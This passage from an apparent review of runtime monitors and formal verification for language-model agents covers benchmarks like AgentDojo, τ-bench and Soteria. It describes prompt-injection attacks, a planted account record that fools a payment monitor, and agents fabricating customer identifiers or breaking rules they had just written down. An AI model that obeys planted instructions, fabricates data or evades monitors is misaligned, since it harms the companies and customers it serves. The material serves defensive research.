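The symbol ":-" means "if", and commas mean "and". The second line passes the label "outside" along the arrows, through any number of steps, and the fourth does the same for secrets. When the agent tries to send the e-mail, FORGE follows the arrows back to both the invoice and the balances, and blocks the e-mail. Evaluating Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always finishes with an answer.

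FORGE checks whether the bank balance could have affected the e-mail, which takes only one run. This is a stricter test than checking whether the balance did affect it, which would still require comparing runs with different balances. FORGE assumes that each of the model's messages depends on everything in the model's input at the time. This assumption can add unnecessary arrows, which can block harmless calls, but a missing arrow could let a harmful one through.

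Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call never runs if the rules derive a denial for it, provided that every relevant call passes through FORGE before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. They describe FORGE as the first work to give formal guarantees of correctness for such systems, although Agent-C already had theorems in 2025.

The graph can also extend across several agents. In MALADE, a system for finding links between drugs and health outcomes, some of the five specialised agents query drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration. FORGE's rule required a supervisor to approve each session of queries separately before it began. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, partly because agents had to obtain approval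 and try again after each refusal.

A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each. In the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
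|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Plus a filter on which tools the agent may use | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Plus FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Plus FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strict rules came from an earlier system, FIDES. They forbid any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the model's input. An invoice agent under such a rule could never pay anybody, because every invoice comes from outside. Under the provenance rules, permission for each call depends instead on whether the user requested its effect and whether its destination comes from an acceptable source, so an agent that has read untrusted text can still do much of its work.

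The benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's calls. Without the attacks that FORGE blocked entirely, the attack success rate under the provenance rules falls to 0.2 per cent. In the remaining cases, the attacker's goal concerned the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. With these rules in force, the mean time per run increased from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds.

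On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, FORGE raised the average success rate of three leading models from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on both with FORGE than without it. The check typically took less than a millisecond, and the median task took at most 7 per cent longer.

### Rules about predicted risk

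A rule can also refer to what the agent is likely to do next. ProbGuard, for example, intervenes when the predicted risk of a violation is too high, and its guarantee is statistical. Such a monitor can react before a forbidden call appears, which helps when blocking the last step would be too late.

Suppose a company has records of 200 runs in which a supplier had just changed its bank details, and in 12 of them the agent then tried to pay an unregistered account. The estimated risk is 6 per cent, so a monitor with a threshold of 5 per cent would prompt the manager to take over whenever a run reached this situation.

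The estimate has a margin of error. For n independent runs, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the estimate p̂ and the true probability p:

> with probability at least 1 − δ, |p̂ − p| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the true risk could be above 15 per cent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 18,400 runs. Like the earlier bounds from testing, this bound does not hold against a fraudster.

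Even if the risk estimates were perfect, some violations would still occur, because the monitor lets every run below the threshold continue. If 1,000 runs each had a 4 per cent risk, about 40 would end in a violation. A company that can state exactly which payments are forbidden should therefore block those payments outright, and use predictions only to step in earlier.

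## What happens to safety and task success when rules are enforced?

A monitor that refuses every payment satisfies the precedence rule, and no supplier ever gets paid. A company therefore needs to measure safety and task completion on the same runs. One measure that combines them is the safe success rate (SSR), which Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define over n runs as

> SSR = (1/n) Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

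Here successᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the task correctly in run i, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke any rule during that run; both are 0 otherwise. The ordinary success rate leaves out the second factor. The difference between the two rates is the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule.

### Why blocking is not enough

Suppose the invoice agent has 100 tasks. It completes 10 of them without trying anything forbidden. In the other 90 it proposes 300 forbidden calls, because it often tries again after a refusal. The monitor blocks 285 of these calls, or 95 per cent. The other 15 get through, each in a different task, and the agent completes all 15 of those tasks. Of the remaining 75 tasks, it completes 5 by permitted means and gives up on 70.

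The SSR is then 15 per cent, from the 10 untroubled tasks and the 5 recoveries. A perfect monitor would also block the remaining 15 calls. If the agent recovered from those refusals at the same rate, one time in 15, the SSR would rise only to 16 per cent, because the agent rarely finds another way to finish a task.

But the monitor has not lowered the SSR. If the unguarded agent would have completed all 90 of those tasks by breaking a rule, its success rate would have been 100 per cent and its SSR only 10 per cent. More generally, a monitor cannot lower the SSR unless it blocks or changes permitted calls, or disturbs the run in some other way, for example by using up the time available. Without such interference, a run that counts towards the SSR ends as it would have without the monitor, because it contains no violation to block. A run with a violation would not have counted anyway.

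### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They compared an unguarded agent with two designs in which the same model planned each step and judged each proposed call. In the stricter design, the judge's prompt included the benchmark's policy rules. A rejected call went back to the model with a reason. After three rejections in a row, the program ran the last proposal anyway, so this was not a monitor in the sense used in the earlier proofs.

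A script then checked the logs of all 2,970 runs for three kinds of violation: changing records before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, and making up identifiers or other data. The table compares the unguarded agent with the stricter design.

| | Success, unguarded | SSR, unguarded | Success, with judge | SSR, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
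| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

According to the study, the judge intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden proposals (with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks), yet the SSR stayed below 5 per cent in most settings. Planning and judging also multiplied the number of tokens the agent used by between 2.0 and 2.8, an increase called the "verifier tax".

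Sah and colleagues attribute the low SSR to a "safety-capability gap", in which the judge can recognise a violation but the agent cannot find a permitted alternative. They also blame made-up identifiers. In one unguarded run, a customer was reluctant to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the agent completed the task.

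The SSR was already close to zero without the judge. With the judge, it was slightly higher in three settings and unchanged in the fourth, so the table doesn't show that enforcement lowers it. Rejections alone also made little difference to ordinary success. In the two designs with a judge, runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent for runs with only rejections and 7.7 per cent for runs with both.

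The 94 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the made-up identifiers. Even with the judge in place, nearly every successful GPT-OSS-20B run on retail tasks contained a violation. Forced acceptance cannot explain this, because only one run in the study succeeded after it. If the audit counted only calls that ran, the judge must have approved nearly all the calls that made these successes unsafe. This may be because the judge's published prompt requires it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, such as the lookup of John Doe.

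The audit may have been too strict. Sah and colleagues present one GPT-OSS-20B airline run as an example of safe recovery under the stricter design, although the table lists a safe success rate of zero for that setting. If the run is among those in the table, the audit must have found a violation in it. The customer in this run typed a user ID and a booking number. The definition of a violation covers any identifier that does not come from retrieved records, so a script that applied it literally would also flag identifiers supplied by the customer. If the audit did this, the true safe success rates could be much higher than the published ones.

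As a remedy, the team proposes a check in ordinary code that rejects any identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result. They did not test it, and it too would need an exception for identifiers that customers type.

### Checks that raised task success

Reddy and colleagues placed four checks of this kind, written in ordinary code, between an agent and an airline's booking tools. One check reads the booking before a cancellation and blocks the cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allow it. The other three cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not yet read. The model receives the reason for each refusal and can try something else.

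With gpt-4o-mini, the checks raised the success rate on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The share of tasks completed on all five tries rose from 8 to 26 per cent. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a check blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, while the change on the other tasks was small enough to be chance. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

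The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate, and all 161 of its refusals were correct. It helped most in a task where the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation, because it uses only the database. Agents with the checks handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16.

Refusals did not always help. In one task the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed on all five tries.

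### Why did the two studies come out differently?

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Reddy and colleagues report ordinary success, not the SSR. They found a sizeable gain in ordinary success, while the judge in the verifier-tax study changed it by between −3.4 and +0.6 percentage points, or roughly not at all. Nobody has audited the airline runs for skipped confirmations or made-up identifiers, so their SSR could be well below 42 per cent.

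The most important difference is probably how a violation affects the task. Both benchmarks score a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. A forbidden cancellation leaves a wrong record and fails the task, so blocking it removes the cause of the failure. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a judge model that reads the whole conversation, classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench as ones where the agent should refuse the request. In these tasks, blocking the forbidden change may be enough, because the database stays correct if the agent makes no other change.

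A skipped confirmation or a made-up identity may not change the final database. The run then already counts as a success, so blocking the call can only preserve that success or lose it. For the invoice agent, paying an unapproved invoice makes the accounts wrong, but paying an approved one without asking for a required confirmation leaves them correct. Enforcing the approval rule can therefore raise the ordinary success rate, while enforcing the confirmation rule can raise only the SSR.

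The kind of check may also matter. *NOMOS* (2026) compares a check in ordinary code with a model judge based on the one in *PolicyGuard*, in the same test set-up. When the judge was a model run locally, the agent succeeded on all five tries for only 16 per cent of tasks, 16 percentage points lower than with the coded check. Otherwise, task success did not differ significantly between the two, although the judge needed 347 model calls and the coded check needed none. A weak judge could therefore explain part of the poor result for GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each of which judged its own proposals.

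Feedback is a less likely explanation, since both teams gave the model a reason for each refusal, though the quality of the reasons may have differed. When the judge rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason each time, and the agent was stuck. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the block from the effect of the message. Giving some agents a detailed reason and others only a refusal would separate the two.

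General ability does not obviously explain the difference either. Without any checks, gpt-4o-mini and GLM-4-9B completed similar shares of their airline tasks, although they were tested on different versions of the benchmark, with different models playing the customer.

Agent-C's results are the best evidence that a low safe success rate (SSR), the rate of tasks completed within the policy, is avoidable. Scored against its own rules, Agent-C roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's SSR on both retail and airline tasks. Dantas and colleagues also report that it raised GPT-5's task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. They attribute the gain to the fact that Agent-C replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one, while other monitors only refuse.

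### False alarms and what a trace records

A monitor can lower the SSR mainly by blocking permitted calls, and Reddy and colleagues saw signs of this. They tested their checks on eight retail tasks where the tools already enforce many of the rules. With the checks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop could be due to chance, but they traced most of it to a coding mistake that blocked corrected attempts.

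*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* measures false alarms on a larger scale, using recorded runs. The researchers wrote five general rules in a temporal logic that can also refer to data and elapsed time. Each rule requires prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device. They then applied MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, to runs from AgentDojo and to STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from calls that mostly look harmless individually.

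The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks and 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on a GPT-4o agent. They also flagged 29.3 per cent of 123 harmless runs. In just over half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, so a live monitor would have had time to act.

Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these figures. The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" has the same effect as "no payment". According to the study, a keyword list would have given the same verdicts.

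More specific rules did better. One flags a payment only if the payee's account has never appeared in earlier account data:

> □(transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p))

The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier moment". A new payment to a supplier's account is allowed if the account appears in the company's past transactions. An account that appears only in the text of an e-mail does not count as known. The table compares this rule, and a similar one for e-mail recipients, with the corresponding general rules.

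| | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office work: any data sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office work: e-mail to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 runs. The general rule flagged 11 of them, and the specific rule flagged 6. But across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the specific rule raised 75 fewer false alarms than the general rule. It could not add any, because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags.

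Even a 24 per cent false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking. If 10 of 1,000 banking runs contained a successful attack, the specific rule would catch 7 of them and also stop about 240 harmless runs. The authors recommend the general rules only for selecting runs for a person to review. They didn't run any agent with the monitor in place, so their figures don't show how many of the stopped tasks an agent would still have completed.

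An attacker can also falsify the history that a rule relies on. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, the attacker's account counted as known in 94 per cent of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule so that an account counts as known only if it appears in the result of a lookup the agent made. This reduced the figure to zero without changing the detection or false-alarm rates. The change would not stop an attacker who controlled the lookup tool.

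The original and repaired rules give identical results on runs without a planted line, so a test that includes no attempt to deceive the monitor cannot distinguish them.

The study concludes that the value of temporal monitoring depends on what the traces record. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start, so nobody can approve a later payment. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 attacks contain an approval before the harmful step. Neither benchmark records real times, so a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old" cannot be tested on them. The researchers demonstrated timed rules on logs they had written themselves, which shows that MonPoly applies such rules correctly but not that the rules catch attacks.

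In τ-bench, where the agent talks with a customer throughout, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would allow a much fairer test.

### How certain are these findings?

Dantas and colleagues graded the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a four-level certainty scale from clinical medicine. They started each claim at "high" and took off one level for each of these problems it had: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Two claims reached "moderate", and neither concerns enforcement. One is that no agent scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that language models usually produce grammatically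 valid temporal-logic formulas, whether or not the formulas have the intended meaning.

The other seven claims received a final rating of "very low", including the verifier tax and the claim that monitors achieve 100 per cent conformance in restricted settings. This rating means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures, not that the claims are false. The rating is also fairly generous, since GRADE normally starts observational evidence at "low".

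The review states the verifier-tax claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but the study's own table contradicts this. The review also relied on one person to select its 38 studies. When three of its authors later screened the results of a repeated search, they agreed well with one another but found 11 relevant works that the review had missed. The 38 studies also do not include the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues.

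Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier-tax figures. They cite another benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40 per cent of tasks while obeying every safety rule, but that benchmark did not test a monitor, so its results do not show the effect of enforcement.

Reddy and colleagues repeated their gpt-4o-mini experiment with new random seeds and 15 tries per task, and success rose from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent, almost the same gain as before. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the repeat used the same 50 tasks and checks. The team looked for a second benchmark where tools carry out forbidden changes without returning an error and agents are likely to request them, but found none that met all their conditions. The nearest independent support comes from FORGE, which used different rules and stronger models on τ²-bench and also found a clear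 gain on airline tasks and very little on retail ones.

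## Can a language model work inside a design that can be verified?

With FORGE and the airline checks, the language model chooses every step and the checks block the bad ones. A developer can also start with a BDI program that a model checker has verified and use a language model inside it. How much of the proof still holds depends on whether the language model only reads text for the agent, tests guards, chooses between plans or writes new ones.

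### When the model only reads

The invoice agent reasons from beliefs such as approved(17), but an e-mail contains ordinary English. Suppose a language model reads each e-mail and answers with items from a fixed list: invoice(17), approved(17), invoice(18) and approved(18). Ordinary code discards any other answer and adds the listed items to the agent's beliefs, where they stay. The effect of the model on a proof can then be worked out in five steps:

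1. The model affects the agent only through these beliefs. It cannot make a payment or change a plan.
2. Whatever the model makes of an e-mail, the agent receives one of 16 combinations of the four items, including none of them.
3. AJPF, the program model checker for BDI languages, already follows every combination of percepts.
4. Every series of answers the model could give is therefore among those in the check, provided that the check lets percepts change at every step and not only after an action, as in the satellite checks.
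5. A property that holds on every branch therefore holds with the language model in place, whatever its weights, its prompt or the text of the e-mails.

In this argument the language model is only an unreliable sensor, so nobody has to analyse it, and all possible e-mails reduce to 16 cases. The property □(A pay(x) → B approved(x)), that the agent pays only invoices it believes to be approved, still holds for both invoices on the list. Extending it to other invoices requires also showing that the plans treat all invoice numbers alike.

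The proof also relies on beliefs remaining once the code has added them, because otherwise one could be withdrawn between the guard test and the payment.

### What a false belief still does

Suppose a fraudster writes, "Your manager approved invoice 17 this morning", and the model outputs invoice(17) and approved(17). Plans B and C then run as they would if the approval were real, and the agent pays. The proof is still correct, because the agent believed the invoice was approved, but the company has lost the money.

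As with the three-state monitor, the remedy is to take approved(x) from the company's approval system and use the model only to detect that an invoice has arrived. The amount should also come from the approval record, so that if the manager approves £500 and the model reads the invoice as £5,000, the agent pays £500.

Liveness is harder to preserve. If the model never reports that invoice 17 has arrived, the agent never pays it, and the checker will find that run because its random percepts include the case where nothing is reported. Excluding the run requires an environment assumption that the model eventually reports every genuine invoice. A company can test this assumption but not prove it. Once the programmer has repaired the fault with invoice 18, the checker can still prove the weaker result that an agent that believes an invoice has arrived and been approved eventually believes it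 is paid, provided that the bank cooperates. This result doesn't guarantee payment if the model also reads the bank's replies, because a false report of paid(17) would satisfy the formula and leave the supplier unpaid.

Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando built ChatBDI, a working system close to this design, so that people can write to existing Jason agents in ordinary language (*Let Me Talk to You!*). ChatBDI first sends each agent extra plans that make it report its program's vocabulary. When a user types a sentence, a language model classifies it as a statement of fact, a question or a request for action. ChatBDI then converts the sentence and each vocabulary item into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, and picks the item closest to the sentence. If no item is close enough, ChatBDI tells the user that the agent did not understand. Otherwise a language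 model fills in the details, such as the date and price of a flight.

The model fills in the details, so there is no fixed, finite list of possible messages, and a check would have to limit them first. A request also posts a goal directly. If somebody writes "please settle invoice 17", the agent may adopt settle(17), but plan C still tests for approval before it pays. Jason also records who sent each belief it receives in a message, so a programmer can make plan C accept approvals only from the approval system.

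Gatti and colleagues tried ChatBDI on two existing multi-agent programs and measured how well it translated sentences into messages, but they did not set out to prove anything about the resulting agents. In what they call a heuristic comparison of designs, they list drawbacks of combining BDI agents with language models, including errors in translating users' messages and a lack of guaranteed control over the agent's replies.

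### When the model tests the guards

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, go further with NatBDI, an agent whose beliefs and plans are English sentences. A NatBDI plan for the invoice agent would look like this:

```
IF your task is to settle invoice 17
CONSIDERING the manager has approved invoice 17
            AND invoice 17 is unpaid
THEN: pay invoice 17
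```

NatBDI tests the guard with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether a reader would accept that one sentence follows from another, a looser test than logical entailment. In an example from Ichida and colleagues, airlines "saw costs grow". Most readers would infer that some companies reported higher costs, although the airlines may not have reported anything. An invoice agent might likewise infer an approval from "the manager had no objection to invoice 17".

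If a checker treats the result of every guard test as arbitrary, it must assume that the payment plan can run at any time. The most it can prove is that the agent pays only after the inference model has accepted the guard, which is the same weak property that a judge model provides. It also can't rely on the guard against paying twice, which a conventional interpreter would check against the stored belief paid(17).

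NatBDI also falls back on a policy learned by trial and error when no plan applies or a plan fails. The agent may therefore take steps that aren't in any plan. Unless a developer restricts what the fallback can do, the agent loses even the guarantee that other BDI programs get from a fixed plan library.

Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science with 30 kinds of task, such as boiling water. They report that the agent performed dramatically better with even a few written plans than with learning alone. This is evidence that the plans are useful, but the contributions they list don't include a proof about the agent's behaviour.

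### When the model chooses between plans

A language model can also serve as the selection function that picks among suitable plans in AgentSpeak. The checker then has to follow every suitable plan at each choice, instead of only the one the interpreter would pick by default. If a safety property holds on all these branches, it holds whichever language model is used.

Verifying each plan separately is enough only if one plan finishes before the next begins. Suppose the company's account holds £5,000 and must never fall below £1,000. Two plans each make a £3,000 payment after checking that it would leave enough money, and each is safe by itself. If the model can also choose which intention to advance, it may run both checks before making either payment, and the account ends up £1,000 overdrawn.

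Liveness is not guaranteed if the library contains a plan for postponing the work, because the model may choose that plan every time. The proof that an agent selects the least bad plan also no longer holds, because it depends on how the plan is chosen, and the model now makes that choice. A developer can preserve this guarantee by having ordinary code rank the plans and letting the model choose only among those tied for first.

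### When the model writes the plans

Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) extend AgentSpeak(L) so that a language model can generate plans while the agent runs. They built a prototype on JaKtA, another BDI platform, and assessed the quality of plans from several models. Good average quality doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is good, so each one needs its own check before the agent adopts it.

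A simple check on generated plans is enough to preserve some properties. The interpreter could reject any generated plan that contains pay(X) or adds the belief approved(X). New plans could still post the goal settle(X), but only the original plan C could execute pay(X), so precedence would still hold and the model checker would not have to run again.

A response guarantee is easier to break because a new plan can interfere with an old one. Suppose the model writes a plan that records each approval in a log, and the interpreter places it before plan B. Both plans have the trigger +approved(X), so Jason selects the new one by default, and the agent logs every approval without paying anyone. Somebody has to check the new plan together with the rest of the library to catch this.

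### Soteria: checking a plan before the first call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that automates such checks for language-model agents. The preparation takes place once for each kind of work. A language model reads the company's policy and the tool descriptions and drafts two sets of rules, which people then correct:

- A tool contract states what must be true before a call and what will be true of its result. For example, pay might require a positive amount.
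- A policy specification is a formula about the calls in a run. For the invoice agent, it could require every pay(x) to come after a get_approval(x) that returned "yes".

The preparation also produces verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. When a task arrives, the model writes a plan that can use these sub-plans. Written out in a simplified form, its plan for settling invoice x might be

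```
LOOKUP:  inv = get_invoice(x), then go to ROUTE
ROUTE:   if inv.amount <= 500, go to PAY
         if inv.amount > 500, go to ASK
ASK:     answer = get_approval(x), then go to DECIDE
DECIDE:  if answer = "yes", go to PAY
PAY:     pay(x, inv.amount), then go to DONE
```

Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program verifier, which tries to prove three things for all possible tool results:

1. Every call satisfies its tool's contract. If the contract of get_invoice promises a positive amount, the call to pay passes.
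2. The plan cannot get stuck. Whatever the earlier results were, at least one guard must be true at each step. This plan fails at DECIDE, because it has no branch for a refusal.
3. Every path satisfies the policy. For the proof, Soteria adds a log of calls to the plan and tests the policy on that log wherever the plan can end. This plan fails again, because a £400 invoice goes from ROUTE to PAY and the log contains no approval.

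The model receives the error messages and tries again, up to eight times in the main tests. Here the model could send every invoice to ASK and add an ending called REFUSED. If no attempt passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan.

The proof treats a tool result as any value that the contract allows, much as AJPF treats percepts. A plan can also call a language model for a judgement, such as which flights to offer, and state a condition that the answer must meet. Dafny assumes that the condition holds, and ordinary code tests it when the answer arrives.

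A plan that calls a sub-plan relies only on the sub-plan's contract, which keeps the proofs small. In a test on airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without them.

A plan could pass all three checks without doing what the user asked, for example by going straight to REFUSED.

### What happens during the run

A language model carries out the verified plan but can deviate from it. Before each call, a monitor checks whether that call, combined with the earlier ones, would break the contract or the policy, and blocks it if so. The model then receives the reason and the rest of the plan. If it tried to pay without asking for approval, the remaining plan would show ASK as the next step. This feedback should help an agent that would otherwise repeat the same mistake.

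Soteria also has a strict mode, in which only the plan's next steps can run. This mode requires a fully verified plan and would block even a harmless lookup that the plan did not include.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks, made up of the airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 Toolathlon tasks involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with an unguarded agent, a judge model, AgentSpec and another rule-based monitor. Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, while the highest conformance among the others was 93 per cent. The table gives the safe success rate, the share of tasks completed without a violation.

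| | Airline: best rival | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best rival | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best rival | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

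The largest gain was for Opus on retail tasks, and it came mostly from getting the agent to act. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the facts and then passed the customer to a human. It made the required change in 57 per cent of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100 per cent under Soteria.

The monitor eliminated the violations. When He and colleagues added the components one at a time on airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, 12 after they added sub-plans, and none after they also added the monitor. Violations remained with verified plans alone because some checks were incomplete and the model did not always follow the plan.

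Some of the comparisons favor Soteria, because He and colleagues scored every system with the rules that Soteria enforces, and corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. One rule requires the agent to call a particular tool before a cancellation, to confirm that the customer has not yet flown. An agent that worked this out from the booking would still count as violating the rule.

Soteria's lead over AgentSpec is also uncertain for GPT-5.4-mini. In five runs of the airline tasks, with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. Soteria kept its perfect conformance in all five runs.

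He and colleagues conclude that an agent can be safe without being less useful. The airline and retail results support this better than the Toolathlon results, where unguarded Opus completed 30.2 per cent of the tasks if violations are ignored and Soteria completed 18.6 per cent. Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it writes a new plan at every turn. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost about 12.5 US cents, compared with 3 cents for the unguarded agent.

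### What Soteria's guarantee depends on

The proof about a plan is sound only if the tool contracts are true. If get_approval sometimes returned "yes" for an invoice the manager had rejected, Dafny would accept plans that pay it. Soteria checks each result against the contract and stops the run if they don't match, but the check happens after the tool has acted, and a wrong "yes" would pass it. The policy formulas must also match the meaning of the written policy.

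Plans may not contain loops, so the invoice agent's plan D, which retries after every rejection by the bank, is not allowed. A plan can still include a fixed number of attempts. This restriction lets the proof cover duties as well as prohibitions. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read each file back after writing it, and Dafny can confirm that every path through the plan does so before it ends. If the model departs from the plan, the monitor checks for unfinished duties when the task ends but, like Agent-C, can only detect them.

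### VReAct: a small test of checks in ordinary code

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) uses "verification" in a weaker sense, to mean checking individual outputs of a language-model agent, and claims no formal guarantees. Each level of a task (the request, its division into subtasks, and the single step) has its own check, and a controller written in ordinary code enforces the results. The pilot left out the check on subtasks.

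With any model, each run ends with either an accepted answer or a refusal that identifies the failed level, as long as each call to the model returns. This is because every retry limit is finite and the controller decides when to stop.

The experiment had only 47 runs on five questions, all with one model of 8 billion parameters. Each question required four linked lookups. The two versions without checks never produced an answer in 20 runs. The version with checks written in code answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. Afoud and Wu say its second five runs repeated the first five exactly, so it answered four of the five questions correctly. The checked version also blocked repeats of identical tool calls, and they acknowledge that this alone might explain the difference in results.

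Adding a planner reduced the score to one in ten. In one run the agent named the wrong navigator at the second of four subtasks and got everything after that wrong, although each answer passed its own check. In Soteria, by contrast, even unverified plans raised the safe success rate on airline tasks, from 34 to 44 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks and models differ too much to establish why the results conflict, but adding a plan evidently does not guarantee an improvement.

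### Does an agent need beliefs, desires and intentions?

Many language-model agents have no separate beliefs, goals or plans, only a growing text that the model rereads. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, regard this as a dangerous trend. They adopt the term "eliminativism" for the assumption that a designer with a capable model no longer needs notions such as belief and intention. They grant that omitting these notions may be a quicker way to build simple systems, but argue that it harms the engineering of larger ones.

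Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, also warn that work on language-model agents risks abandoning decades of established principles and solving old problems again. They point out that telling a conventional knowledge base a fact changes what it stores, whereas a language model can use a fact from its prompt during that session without any change to its weights. This difference favours a separate store of beliefs. For example, an invoice agent that has to remember an approval next week needs a record outside the model.

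One objection is that calling text a belief or an intention guarantees nothing. A model can write "Intention: ask the manager" and then call pay(17), unless a program compares the two. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested similarly wrote a rule down and then broke it. The written intention may not even be the reason for the call, unlike an entry in a BDI interpreter's record.

In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) use the same formal vocabulary in two ways. One experiment tests whether giving it to language models helps them detect contradictions and describe mental states coherently. Another loads it into SEMAS, a reasoning platform that stores beliefs and intentions. Better descriptions may help a person follow what an agent is doing, but only the SEMAS experiment uses a program that acts on the stored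 beliefs and intentions according to fixed rules.

Some advocates of BDI structure accept the objection. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) would let a model propose beliefs and draft plans, but have the surrounding program adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. The program would then carry out an adopted intention in checked steps until a stated condition, such as new evidence, triggered reconsideration.

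The objection seems right about what can be proved. NatBDI has beliefs, goals and plans, but it loses most of the usual guarantees because a language model decides whether the guards hold. Soteria has no beliefs or desires in the BDI sense, but a program enforces its rules, so it can guarantee that no call breaks them. Such systems could still use the rules from BDI research for suspending or dropping a half-finished goal, which would help an agent that writes a new plan every time the customer replies.

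## What do these guarantees take for granted?

Soteria's guarantee protects the company's money only if a "yes" from get_approval means that the manager agreed, the formulas match the written policy, every payment goes through the monitor, and the software in use is the software that the proof describes. Proofs about BDI agents and reactive robots depend on the same kinds of assumption.

### From what a robot believes to what is true

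Dennis and colleagues use a small example to show how to turn a result about beliefs into a result about the world. After an earthquake, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a buried person. Its sensors detect the person only when the robot is in the same square. The robot picks an unchecked square, goes there, and marks it as empty if its sensors detect nobody. It repeats this until it sees the person or believes the whole area is empty.

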